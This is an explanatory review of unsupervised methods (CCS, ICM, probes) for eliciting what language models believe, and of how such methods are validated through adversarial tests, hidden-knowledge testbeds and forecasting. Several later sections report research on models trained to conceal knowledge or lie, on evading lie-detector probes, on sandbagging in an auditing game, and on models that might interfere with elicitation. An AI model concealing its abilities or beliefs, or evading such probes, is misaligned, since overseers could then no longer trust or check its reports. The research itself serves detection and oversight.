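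The theorems do not show that CCS would learn such a probe. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only find what the activations encode linearly. Both statements in a pair contain the same question, so the probe can give them opposite verdicts only if the activations encode how the feature combines with the answer "Yes" or "No". This leaves far fewer possible probes than the theorems allow, but the loss still doesn't favour truth among them. What CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and in experiments with planted features it often found the planted one.

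The best evidence for CCS is that its probes work on tasks they were not trained on. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, compared with 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had learned a quirk of the reviews would be unlikely to work on questions about common sense. But a probe that tracked human opinion could transfer as well as one that tracked truth, because people can answer nearly all of these questions.

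"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested CCS with prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. This might mean that CCS can find correct answers in a model's activations even when its output is wrong. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prompts may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy simply because they were unusual.

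Burns has suggested that a model may have few enough truth-like features for developers to list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model may represent what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs may be consistent enough to pass the test, and adding more consistency rules would not necessarily exclude them.

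Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as ICM's answer to this problem. Mutual predictability excludes features that the model can't infer from labelled examples, and the words "True" and "False" presumably steer the search towards truth. But expert opinion is also predictable from examples, and ICM has been good at inferring the opinions of particular groups.

### Why a method's own score cannot validate it

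CCS searches for labellings with a low loss, and ICM searches for labellings with a high score, so a good result on either measure mainly shows that the search succeeded. It gives a developer with no gold labels little reason to trust the labelling.

A more basic problem is that the score also depends only on the model, the questions and the labels. Suppose a model firmly believes that a drug is safe, but nobody knows whether it is. If the drug is harmful, the label "safe" is wrong, but it gets the same score as it would if the drug were safe. The model's beliefs may reflect evidence about the drug, but the score can't show how well they do, which is what the developer wants to find out.

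A score might still be a useful sign of accuracy. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports preliminary experiments in which measures of coherence predicted truthfulness better than another language model's verdicts did. Showing this required an independent standard of truthfulness. To rely on the score where no such standard exists, a developer has to make the transfer assumption again, this time about the score's relationship to truthfulness.

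The paper's main theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it defines accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from the process that generated the data. If that process is people writing what they believe, a good human simulator counts as accurate.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a test distinguishes between two explanations. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a method tracks the truth and that it imitates experts. The developer sets a pass mark in advance and runs a test. If the method passes, the odds change as follows:

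new odds = old odds × (chance of passing if it tracks truth ÷ chance of passing if it imitates experts)

Passing a test on questions that experts nearly always get right is weak evidence that a method tracks the truth rather than imitating experts. A truth-tracking method might pass such a test 95% of the time and an imitator 90% of the time. If the two were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of truth-tracking only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

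On a test made up of questions that experts get wrong, a truth-tracking method might pass 80% of the time, since the model may share some of the experts' mistakes, and an imitator only 10% of the time. A pass on this test alone raises the probability that the method tracks truth from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. The table also shows the probabilities when the developer runs both tests, assuming that the results are independent under each explanation.

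| Result | Probability that the method tracks truth |
| --- | --- |
| No test yet | 50% |
| Passes where experts are right | 51% |
| Passes where experts are wrong | 89% |
| Passes both | 89% |
| Passes where experts are right, fails where they are wrong | 19% |

Passing more tests where experts are right is a poor substitute for passing one where they are wrong. It would take 39 such passes to provide as much evidence, even if the tests were independent. Real benchmarks aren't independent, because a method that imitates experts well enough to pass one will probably pass the others.

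The 89% figure also holds only if there are just two possible explanations. Suppose the developer initially assigns a 40% probability to truth-tracking, 40% to imitation and 20% to leaked answers, and that a method with leaked answers passes 95% of the time. After a pass on the questions that experts get wrong, the probability of truth-tracking rises only to about 58%, while the probability of leaked answers rises to about 35%.

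Leaks are a particular danger on questions that experts got wrong. To mark the answers, somebody has to know that the experts were wrong, and that person has quite possibly written about it. A model trained on the correction can pass by recalling it, even if its own judgment is no better than the experts'.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Even a method that finds a model's beliefs on checkable tasks might not do so on uncheckable ones. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are unusually favourable. In them, no feature is more salient than truth, about half the items are true, and the model can give a definite answer to every question. A collection of open research questions may have none of these properties.

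There is evidence on a related question, whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this on six benchmarks of reasoning, science and maths. They measured difficulty with item response theory, a technique from educational testing, using the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each benchmark. The technique gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that the formula

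P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β))

fits the results as well as possible. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

Kordi and colleagues then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were mostly limited to questions of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. Sometimes a model did worse than it had before training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly and performance was poor on the harder half. Results varied between benchmarks. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while Llama models mostly did not.

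Earlier work was more encouraging. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues think such studies may have overestimated how well training on easy data works, because they used only two or three levels of difficulty and often relied on human ideas of what is hard. In their own data, human measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps had little to do with what was hard for models. The number of steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

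This evidence bears only indirectly on unsupervised elicitation. Kordi and colleagues trained on gold labels and tested whether the resulting skill carried over. An unsupervised method can run on the hard questions themselves, so its reliability has to carry over rather than any trained skill. Even the hardest questions in the study had known answers, so it can't show what happens on tasks humans are unable to check.

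The mismatch between human and model difficulty also gives some grounds for optimism. A question that people can't check may be easy for a model, so it need not be harder for the model than the questions on which the method worked. But developers can't use human difficulty to identify these questions, and measuring difficulty as Kordi and colleagues did requires known answers.

Better models may make elicitation easier. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues found that ICM fell somewhat short of gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. However, a stronger model probably also represents human opinion more accurately, so the improvement isn't evidence that ICM tracks the truth rather than imitating human opinion.

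### False beliefs and failed elicitation

Even if the method finds what the model believes about an uncheckable question, that belief may be false. Models learn mostly from human writing, and much of that writing may be wrong on questions that people can't settle. The model may also have no settled belief. Burns and colleagues note that CCS works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. They don't know exactly when this happens.

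Models plausibly have some accurate beliefs about things people don't know, because true information about the world often helps to predict text, and a model can combine evidence from more sources than any person could read. The models' success at guessing bloggers' gender shows that they can be much better than people at a particular judgement. But the training text contained plenty of evidence relevant to that task, and it may not contain as much for a question in AI safety that nobody has studied properly.

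A wrong answer can therefore come from a failure to elicit a true belief or from the faithful report of a false one. For a true-or-false question on which the model has a belief, there are four possibilities:

| Model's belief | What the method reports | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | The belief | Right |
| True | The opposite | Wrong: elicitation failed |
| False | The belief | Wrong: elicitation worked |
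| False | The opposite | Right: elicitation failed |

The last row makes sense because a method that reports expert opinion will be right when the experts are right and the model is wrong. A failure of elicitation can therefore raise accuracy.

Researchers who have gold labels can get some idea of which failure they are seeing by training a second probe on them. Burns and colleagues found that such probes averaged 83.7% accuracy, 12.5 points more than CCS. At least some of that difference is probably due to information in the activations that CCS missed. Farquhar and colleagues found a starker difference with T5, a Google language model, where unsupervised probes did no better than chance at identifying a text's topic but a probe trained with labels could identify it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a probe trained on labels may learn to combine information in ways the model never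 does.

The remedy depends on the failure. If the model has the right belief, a better elicitation method could bring it out. If the belief is false, the model needs new evidence or better training, because a better elicitation method would only make it report the false belief more reliably.

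## Tests built to make the methods fail

Researchers can modify an ordinary benchmark so that the correct answers differ from those a rival explanation predicts. They add a difficulty they expect in real use and keep the gold labels for scoring.

One such difficulty is a remark in the prompt that supports one of two answers. If the researchers choose that answer at random, the remark matches the gold label about half the time. A method that tracks truth perfectly will then agree with every gold label, while a method that only follows the remarks will agree with about half of them.

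Most methods fall somewhere in between. Suppose a method follows the remark on a share s of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a. Its overall accuracy is

(1 − s)a + s/2

which is s(a − ½) lower than it would be without the remarks. If accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, s is one third. A drop of ten points can therefore mean that the remark decided every third answer.

### Planted words and opinions

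Farquhar and colleagues, who had proved that the loss used by CCS does not single out truth, also tested what CCS finds in practice. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, to test whether CCS and two other unsupervised methods could sort film reviews into positive and negative. All three did this well until the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, which reduced accuracy to 50%. The other two methods then mostly sorted the prompts by their last word, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

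Real data is unlikely to contain anything so crude, so the researchers next added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion of the review, and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether two words matched, since Alice's opinion and the answer at the end of the prompt each contained either "positive" or "negative".

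In a further experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion of each new text from examples in the prompt. In these examples, Alice named the topic of every text correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong out of dislike for capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer. CCS can therefore pick up an opinion that the prompt doesn't state, but this may depend on the random starting point.

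Ordinary differences in prompt wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for a literal reading of each question, though other models showed less of a pattern. Without gold labels, a developer couldn't tell which wording to use.

### Features more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested for the same failure with more methods and more realistic data. They gave each method a base model (Llama 3.1 8B or 70B), unlabelled examples of a task, and labelled examples of a much easier task. Besides CCS and bootstrapping, they tested PCA probes, which use the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. They also tested an easy-to-hard probe, which learns from labelled comparisons of numbers and then judges the harder task. They did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model,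 so bootstrapping is the method in their results most similar to ICM.

In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model compared two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues picked one of the two at random and gave it an extra feature. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When it was written in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2. They suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

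Trusting a professor about school maths is reasonable, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this professor was right only half the time, so some of the drop may come from a sensible use of evidence. But deferring to experts helps little on tasks that humans can't check, because developers want answers that the experts can't provide.

Naturally occurring features caused more trouble. The experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. An unsupervised method has no training labels, so only the prompt indicates which label to report. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct,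 every method except some ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better.

A small model may not know whether a politician's claim was accurate, which could explain some of the wrong answers. But a developer without gold labels would still have mistaken political leaning for truth.

The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception, although it had failed on LIAR.

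### When nearly all the examples have the same label

Developers who want to detect rare misbehaviour will mostly have examples of good behaviour to train on. This is a problem for CCS and PCA probes, because both first subtract the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and do the same for the "No" statements.

Suppose one number in the model's activations is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. For a correct claim, the "Yes" statement is true and the "No" statement is false, so the difference between them is 2. For an incorrect claim, it is −2. If a share q of the training claims is correct, the average difference is 4q − 2. Subtracting it leaves

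- 4(1 − q) for a correct claim
- −4q for an incorrect claim

In a balanced set, q is ½, the two values are 2 and −2, and their variance is 4. If 99% of the claims are correct, nearly all of them have the value 0.04, and the variance is about 0.16, or 4% of the variance in the balanced set. If every claim is correct, every value is zero, so truth adds no variation to the training data. A probe that looks for such variation will then find something other than truth.

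The GSM8K results only partly matched this prediction. CCS and PCA probes did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as on a balanced set, even though the calculation is the same with correct and incorrect swapped. Wrong solutions may differ in how strongly the model represents them as wrong, which would leave some variation for the probes to find, but Canavan and colleagues did not test this.

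In a more realistic test, the methods had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, the easy-to-hard probe was the only method with an AUROC above 0.75. The proportion of harmless sequences could not affect this probe, because it was trained only on comparisons of numbers. The probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS trained on a balanced set reached about 0.75.

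Unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even when the training set was balanced. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this to other salient features, such as answer length.

The dataset also has a flaw that could raise scores. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method that recognized the weaker model's steps perfectly, and guessed on the remaining sequences, would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79 without using any information about what the commands do. A probe trained on comparing numbers probably didn't learn to recognize another model's style, so this flaw is less likely to explain its 0.87.

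Even an AUROC of 0.87 leaves many rare threats undetected. For example, a developer might have 10,000 sequences, 100 of them malicious, and inspect the 100 that a method scores as most suspicious. If the scores of malicious and benign sequences follow normal curves of equal width, the inspected sequences would include about 21 malicious ones at an AUROC of 0.87 and about 8 at an AUROC of 0.75.

### Questions without an answer

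A collection of open research questions will probably include some that the model can't answer. A useful method would score these near the middle of its scale. To test whether methods do this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These statements have no objectively correct label. An ideal method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect solutions very low, and political statements in between.

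The researchers measured this with relative confidence. Let G be the scores for maths and P the scores for politics, with means μ_G and μ_P. Relative confidence is the part of the total variance that comes from within the maths scores:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The table gives some invented examples, each with equal numbers of high and low scores.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
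| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and −1 | all 0 | 100% |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 80% |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 50% |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | −0.8 and −1.2 | 2% |

The last row represents a method that has learned to distinguish maths from politics. It gives each subject its own range of scores, and whether a solution is correct has little effect on the score.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two means are equal, a result of 60% means the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the maths scores. These methods could separate right solutions from wrong ones, but their scores barely indicated that the political statements had no right answer.

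The companion post gives two reasons for the low figures. Some unsupervised methods had learned to separate maths from politics, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapping treated the political statements as ordinary factual claims and labelled all the liberal ones correct.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that few real datasets would mix two such different subjects, so separating them may be partly an artefact of the test. Value statements are also an imperfect substitute for factual questions that are too hard. The bootstrapping result is more worrying because a method could just as easily pick one side of a scientific dispute and label it correct throughout.

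### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or PCA components. They hoped this would help because one probe might track truth even if the most prominent one did not. In one version, they went through the probes in turn and reversed any that disagreed with the running total on more than half the examples. This can't help if most of the probes follow the same wrong feature.

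In another version, each probe's weight depended on how well it performed on the easy labelled questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons got about 55 times the weight of one at chance level. The researchers also trained single probes to minimize the CCS loss on the hard questions and match the labels on the easy ones.

Some of these combinations worked on some tasks. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning on LIAR. But on the news-site comments, the same kind of ensemble followed toxicity when the prompt was about explicitness. No method did reliably well across all three challenges. A developer with an uncheckable task could not tell whether the task was more like LIAR or the comments.

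### Models with known hidden knowledge

Researchers plant features in questions to test whether a method confuses those features with truth. They have also tested whether a method can recover the truth from a model that gives false answers, using models shown to contain information that their answers leave out.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. For instance, "Bob" accepted a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. They scored each probe by the share of a gap it recovered:

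recovery = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was 0.53 on average, from probes trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe, which was trained on labels, reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions. Unsupervised methods can also train on the hard questions, but when the researchers trained CCS on all the questions, including Bob's, recovery fell to 15%. They concluded that CCS gained nothing from being unsupervised. It was also sensitive to wording. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CCS trained on easy questions recovered 67% of the gap when every prompt had the same format and none when the format varied.

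*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that their own developers, rather than researchers, had trained to suppress politically sensitive facts. The models often make false claims about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have evidently learned some of the facts.

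The test consists of 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. An uncensored model supplied the facts, and a second model checked them. For each question, the second model also recorded which facts each of ten answers stated and which it contradicted. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller of the two main models recovered 26% of the facts in ordinary use and 73% with the best method. None of the training data concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. No method eliminated false answers.

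The 73% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. Most of the methods in this study were also not unsupervised in the sense used here. The suppressed facts are common knowledge outside China, so a method that reported informed human opinion would also do well. Such a method would also do well on the questions about Alice and Bob, since anyone can look up the answers.

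Some hidden-knowledge tests also check whether a method reports knowledge that isn't there. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a probe on models that were concealing answers they knew to multiple-choice questions. The probe identified the right answer with 70–87% accuracy, depending on the model. On questions the models did not know, its accuracy was 28–40%, compared with 25% for guessing. It fell to a similar level after training that removed the knowledge. The main version of the method learns from questions that the model answered correctly, so someone has to know which those are, although Dingeto describes the method as needing no outside labels. A model trained to evade the probe can also defeat it.

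### Whether the model believes what it hides

To score a hidden-knowledge test, researchers need to know what the model believes, which is often harder to establish than the right answer. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe the sky is blue, might now believe it is green, or might have learned the words as a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives evidence that even a prompt can change what a model believes, so contradictory answers under different prompts may both be honest.

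In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief while their final answers denied it.

Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these 13 models. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 81–85% on ordinary models prompted to lie, but 50–65% on these. Guessing would give 50%. A detector that read the models' reasoning still reached 82%, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm the models' beliefs, which gave this detector an advantage.

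To show that a test model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, and that already requires a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some existing technique can expose. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They labelled lies by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and about 25% of the labels changed when another model reviewed them.

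*Telling FIBS* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about probes, after tests that included models with instilled beliefs and the 90 questions on censored subjects. But detection may be harder when people try to prevent it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and others, in which investigators judged whether each of five models was hiding its abilities and were right about at most two.

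It is unclear whether these results would improve with larger models. Canavan and colleagues mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters and sometimes one with 70 billion, both far behind the strongest systems of 2026. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. But *Seamless Deception* (2026), which studied models trained to conceal knowledge, concludes that larger models conceal it better.

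A model that misreports its beliefs to pursue its own goals is a harder case still, because it might recognize an attempt at elicitation and interfere with it. Canavan and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. In the other tests, the models misreported because of a prompt or because of training that the researchers knew about or had carried out themselves, so success on those tests is weak evidence that a method would work on a model pursuing its own goals.

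### Silent failures

Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised elicitation can fail without anyone noticing. A method that follows the wrong feature still labels every example, and the labels may not look wrong. On LIAR, most methods labeled statements by political leaning instead of truthfulness, which was detectable only by comparing their labels with the gold labels.

The researchers' example is a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Developers might test it on school maths, get a good score and start using it. If it missed most violations, its reports would look the same as if there were few to find. Spot checks would not help much, because people can only check the cases they understand, and the method may well be right about those. The failure might go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

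To reduce this risk, Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data with the difficulties of the intended task. Failing such a test is a good reason not to use a method, but passing is less informative because researchers can only test for features they have thought of. Canavan's team could test for political leaning because someone had already labelled the statements for it, but nobody can build a test around a salient feature of research questions that nobody has noticed. The team acknowledges that a method could pass every test in their datasets and still fail on a real task because of a difficulty nobody foresaw.

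## Predictions that resolve later

In all the tests described so far, somebody already knew the answers. Questions about the future avoid this. Developers ask a model how likely it is that, say, a certain bill will become law by June, store the answer with its date, and wait. Nobody can check the answer when the model gives it, but anyone can by the end of June.

A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known. Each question needs a deadline and rules precise enough to decide whether the event happened. The developers have to fix the method, the prompt and the list of questions in advance, so that they can't drop the failures later. They can't tune the method on gold labels, as researchers did in other tests, because the outcomes don't exist yet.

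### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The table gives an invented example.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.16 |

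A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score rewards honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of q and the forecaster answers p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only if p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it.

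Because of that second term, scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which half the events have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts the 5% events perfectly, but gives every other event a 50% chance, scores 0.125. One that gives every rare event a 5% chance, but lowers its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and looks better. A comparison of two methods should therefore use the same questions for both.

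Accuracy on yes-or-no answers can mislead even more, because most events that people ask about don't happen. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,427 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 83% of them had resolved to "No". A method that labelled every claim "False" would be 83% accurate on these questions, and mutual predictability alone favours such uniform labels. Giving every event a 17% chance would result in a Brier score of 0.14, which also looks respectable next to the 0.25 that comes from giving every event a 50% chance.

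### What a model can still copy

Testing a model on future events rules out memorised answers, because no text written before an event contains its outcome. It also includes questions that experts get wrong, which are the most informative kind, and their mistakes can't be corrected in print until after the model has answered.

But the model can still copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold prediction market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A model that repeated their forecast would score as well as they did, so a human simulator can get a good Brier score wherever people forecast well. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a model's advantage over the human crowd.

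On ForecastBench, a leading benchmark of this kind, that advantage has been hard to find. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms, and the test normally includes a recent crowd forecast in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the crowd forecasts they were given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the crowd forecast, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons.

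ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On its index, always answering 50% scores 50, and higher is better. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Almost all of the models' apparent skill came from the price. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, because a model could arrive at the same number independently.

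### Backtests and their leaks

A live test is not complete until its last question resolves. To get results sooner, researchers often use a backtest, in which the model forecasts past events using only information from before a chosen date, though keeping later information out is difficult.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A backtest run in 2025 includes only questions that have already resolved, and by then this one could only have resolved to "No". A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another allowed such shortcuts.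 Researchers can prevent this by including only questions whose answer would be known by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset of such questions included whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand. Even simple classifiers were over 80% accurate on the dataset's yes-or-no questions.

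**Training cutoffs.** Developers usually state when their model's knowledge ends, but they don't guarantee the date. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The only safe limit is the model's release date.

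Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't reliably reveal a leak either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, even though all the outcomes came too late to be in the training data. Models have more information about the period around their cutoff, so they forecast events close to it better. Researchers would usually take such a difference in scores as a sign of leaked answers.

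A partial memory can also distort the score a great deal. Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance without any memory of the outcome, and a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%. If the event happened, the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04. In general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the score by (1 − w)², so moving it halfway removes 75% of the error.

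Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in forecast error at the model's training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. Another option is to compare the model with one whose training ended before the events. Both methods need information from outside the backtest, and Zhang and Stadie prove that it is impossible to tell from the forecasts and outcomes alone how much leakage has improved a score.

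Most forecasting systems search the web, and researchers have often relied on a search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this practice on nearly 400 resolved questions per search engine. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some websites had updated old articles without changing their dates, and others showed links to recent stories beside old articles.

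A model that forecast from pages with strong leaks had a Brier score of 0.10. With leak-free pages it scored 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%.

Filtering search results by date can't remove every trace of later knowledge, because today's search engine ranks old pages using information from after the cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results included an article on how the Electoral College works. The date became widely associated with the Electoral College only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

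**Frozen archives.** A safer approach is to save the sources in advance. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports in *Backtesting with LLMs* that it collects 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question at the time of the forecast, and that its models later search only those pages.

Ye and colleagues built Hindcast on an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each of 216 Polymarket questions, a model can read only what people had written before a set date. The researchers tested nine models released before the period in question. Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of them, and the best went from 0.234 to 0.179.

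On entertainment questions, the archive made the models worse. Most of these questions were about whether a particular song would be number one in the US charts that week, and the answer was nearly always no. The models mostly answered no without the archive, but with it they found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence. The posts misled the models much as the professor's remark misled unsupervised methods in the tests by Canavan and colleagues, except that nobody planted the posts.

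Hindcast includes only questions for which a search of the archive found strong evidence supporting the actual outcome. This probably excluded many surprising outcomes, so the questions may be easier than those forecasters face in practice.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs live contests between bots and professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

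The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points is about what results when one team gives that outcome 60.2% and the other gives it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had been 20 points behind, which is about the gap between giving it 49% and giving it 60%. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points.

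People still did better individually, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. Choosing good bots also mattered, because a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

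These systems do much more than elicit one model's existing beliefs. The leading system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models, so its success doesn't show whether a label-free method would produce good forecasts.

### Testing label-free methods on open questions

No published study appears to have applied ICM, CCS or a similar method to questions that were still open, or to the results of experiments that nobody had yet run. Wen, the first author of the ICM paper, has suggested training AI agents on superhuman tasks for which correct answers are available, such as predicting research results. That training would use labels, but the same tasks could also test a method that uses none.

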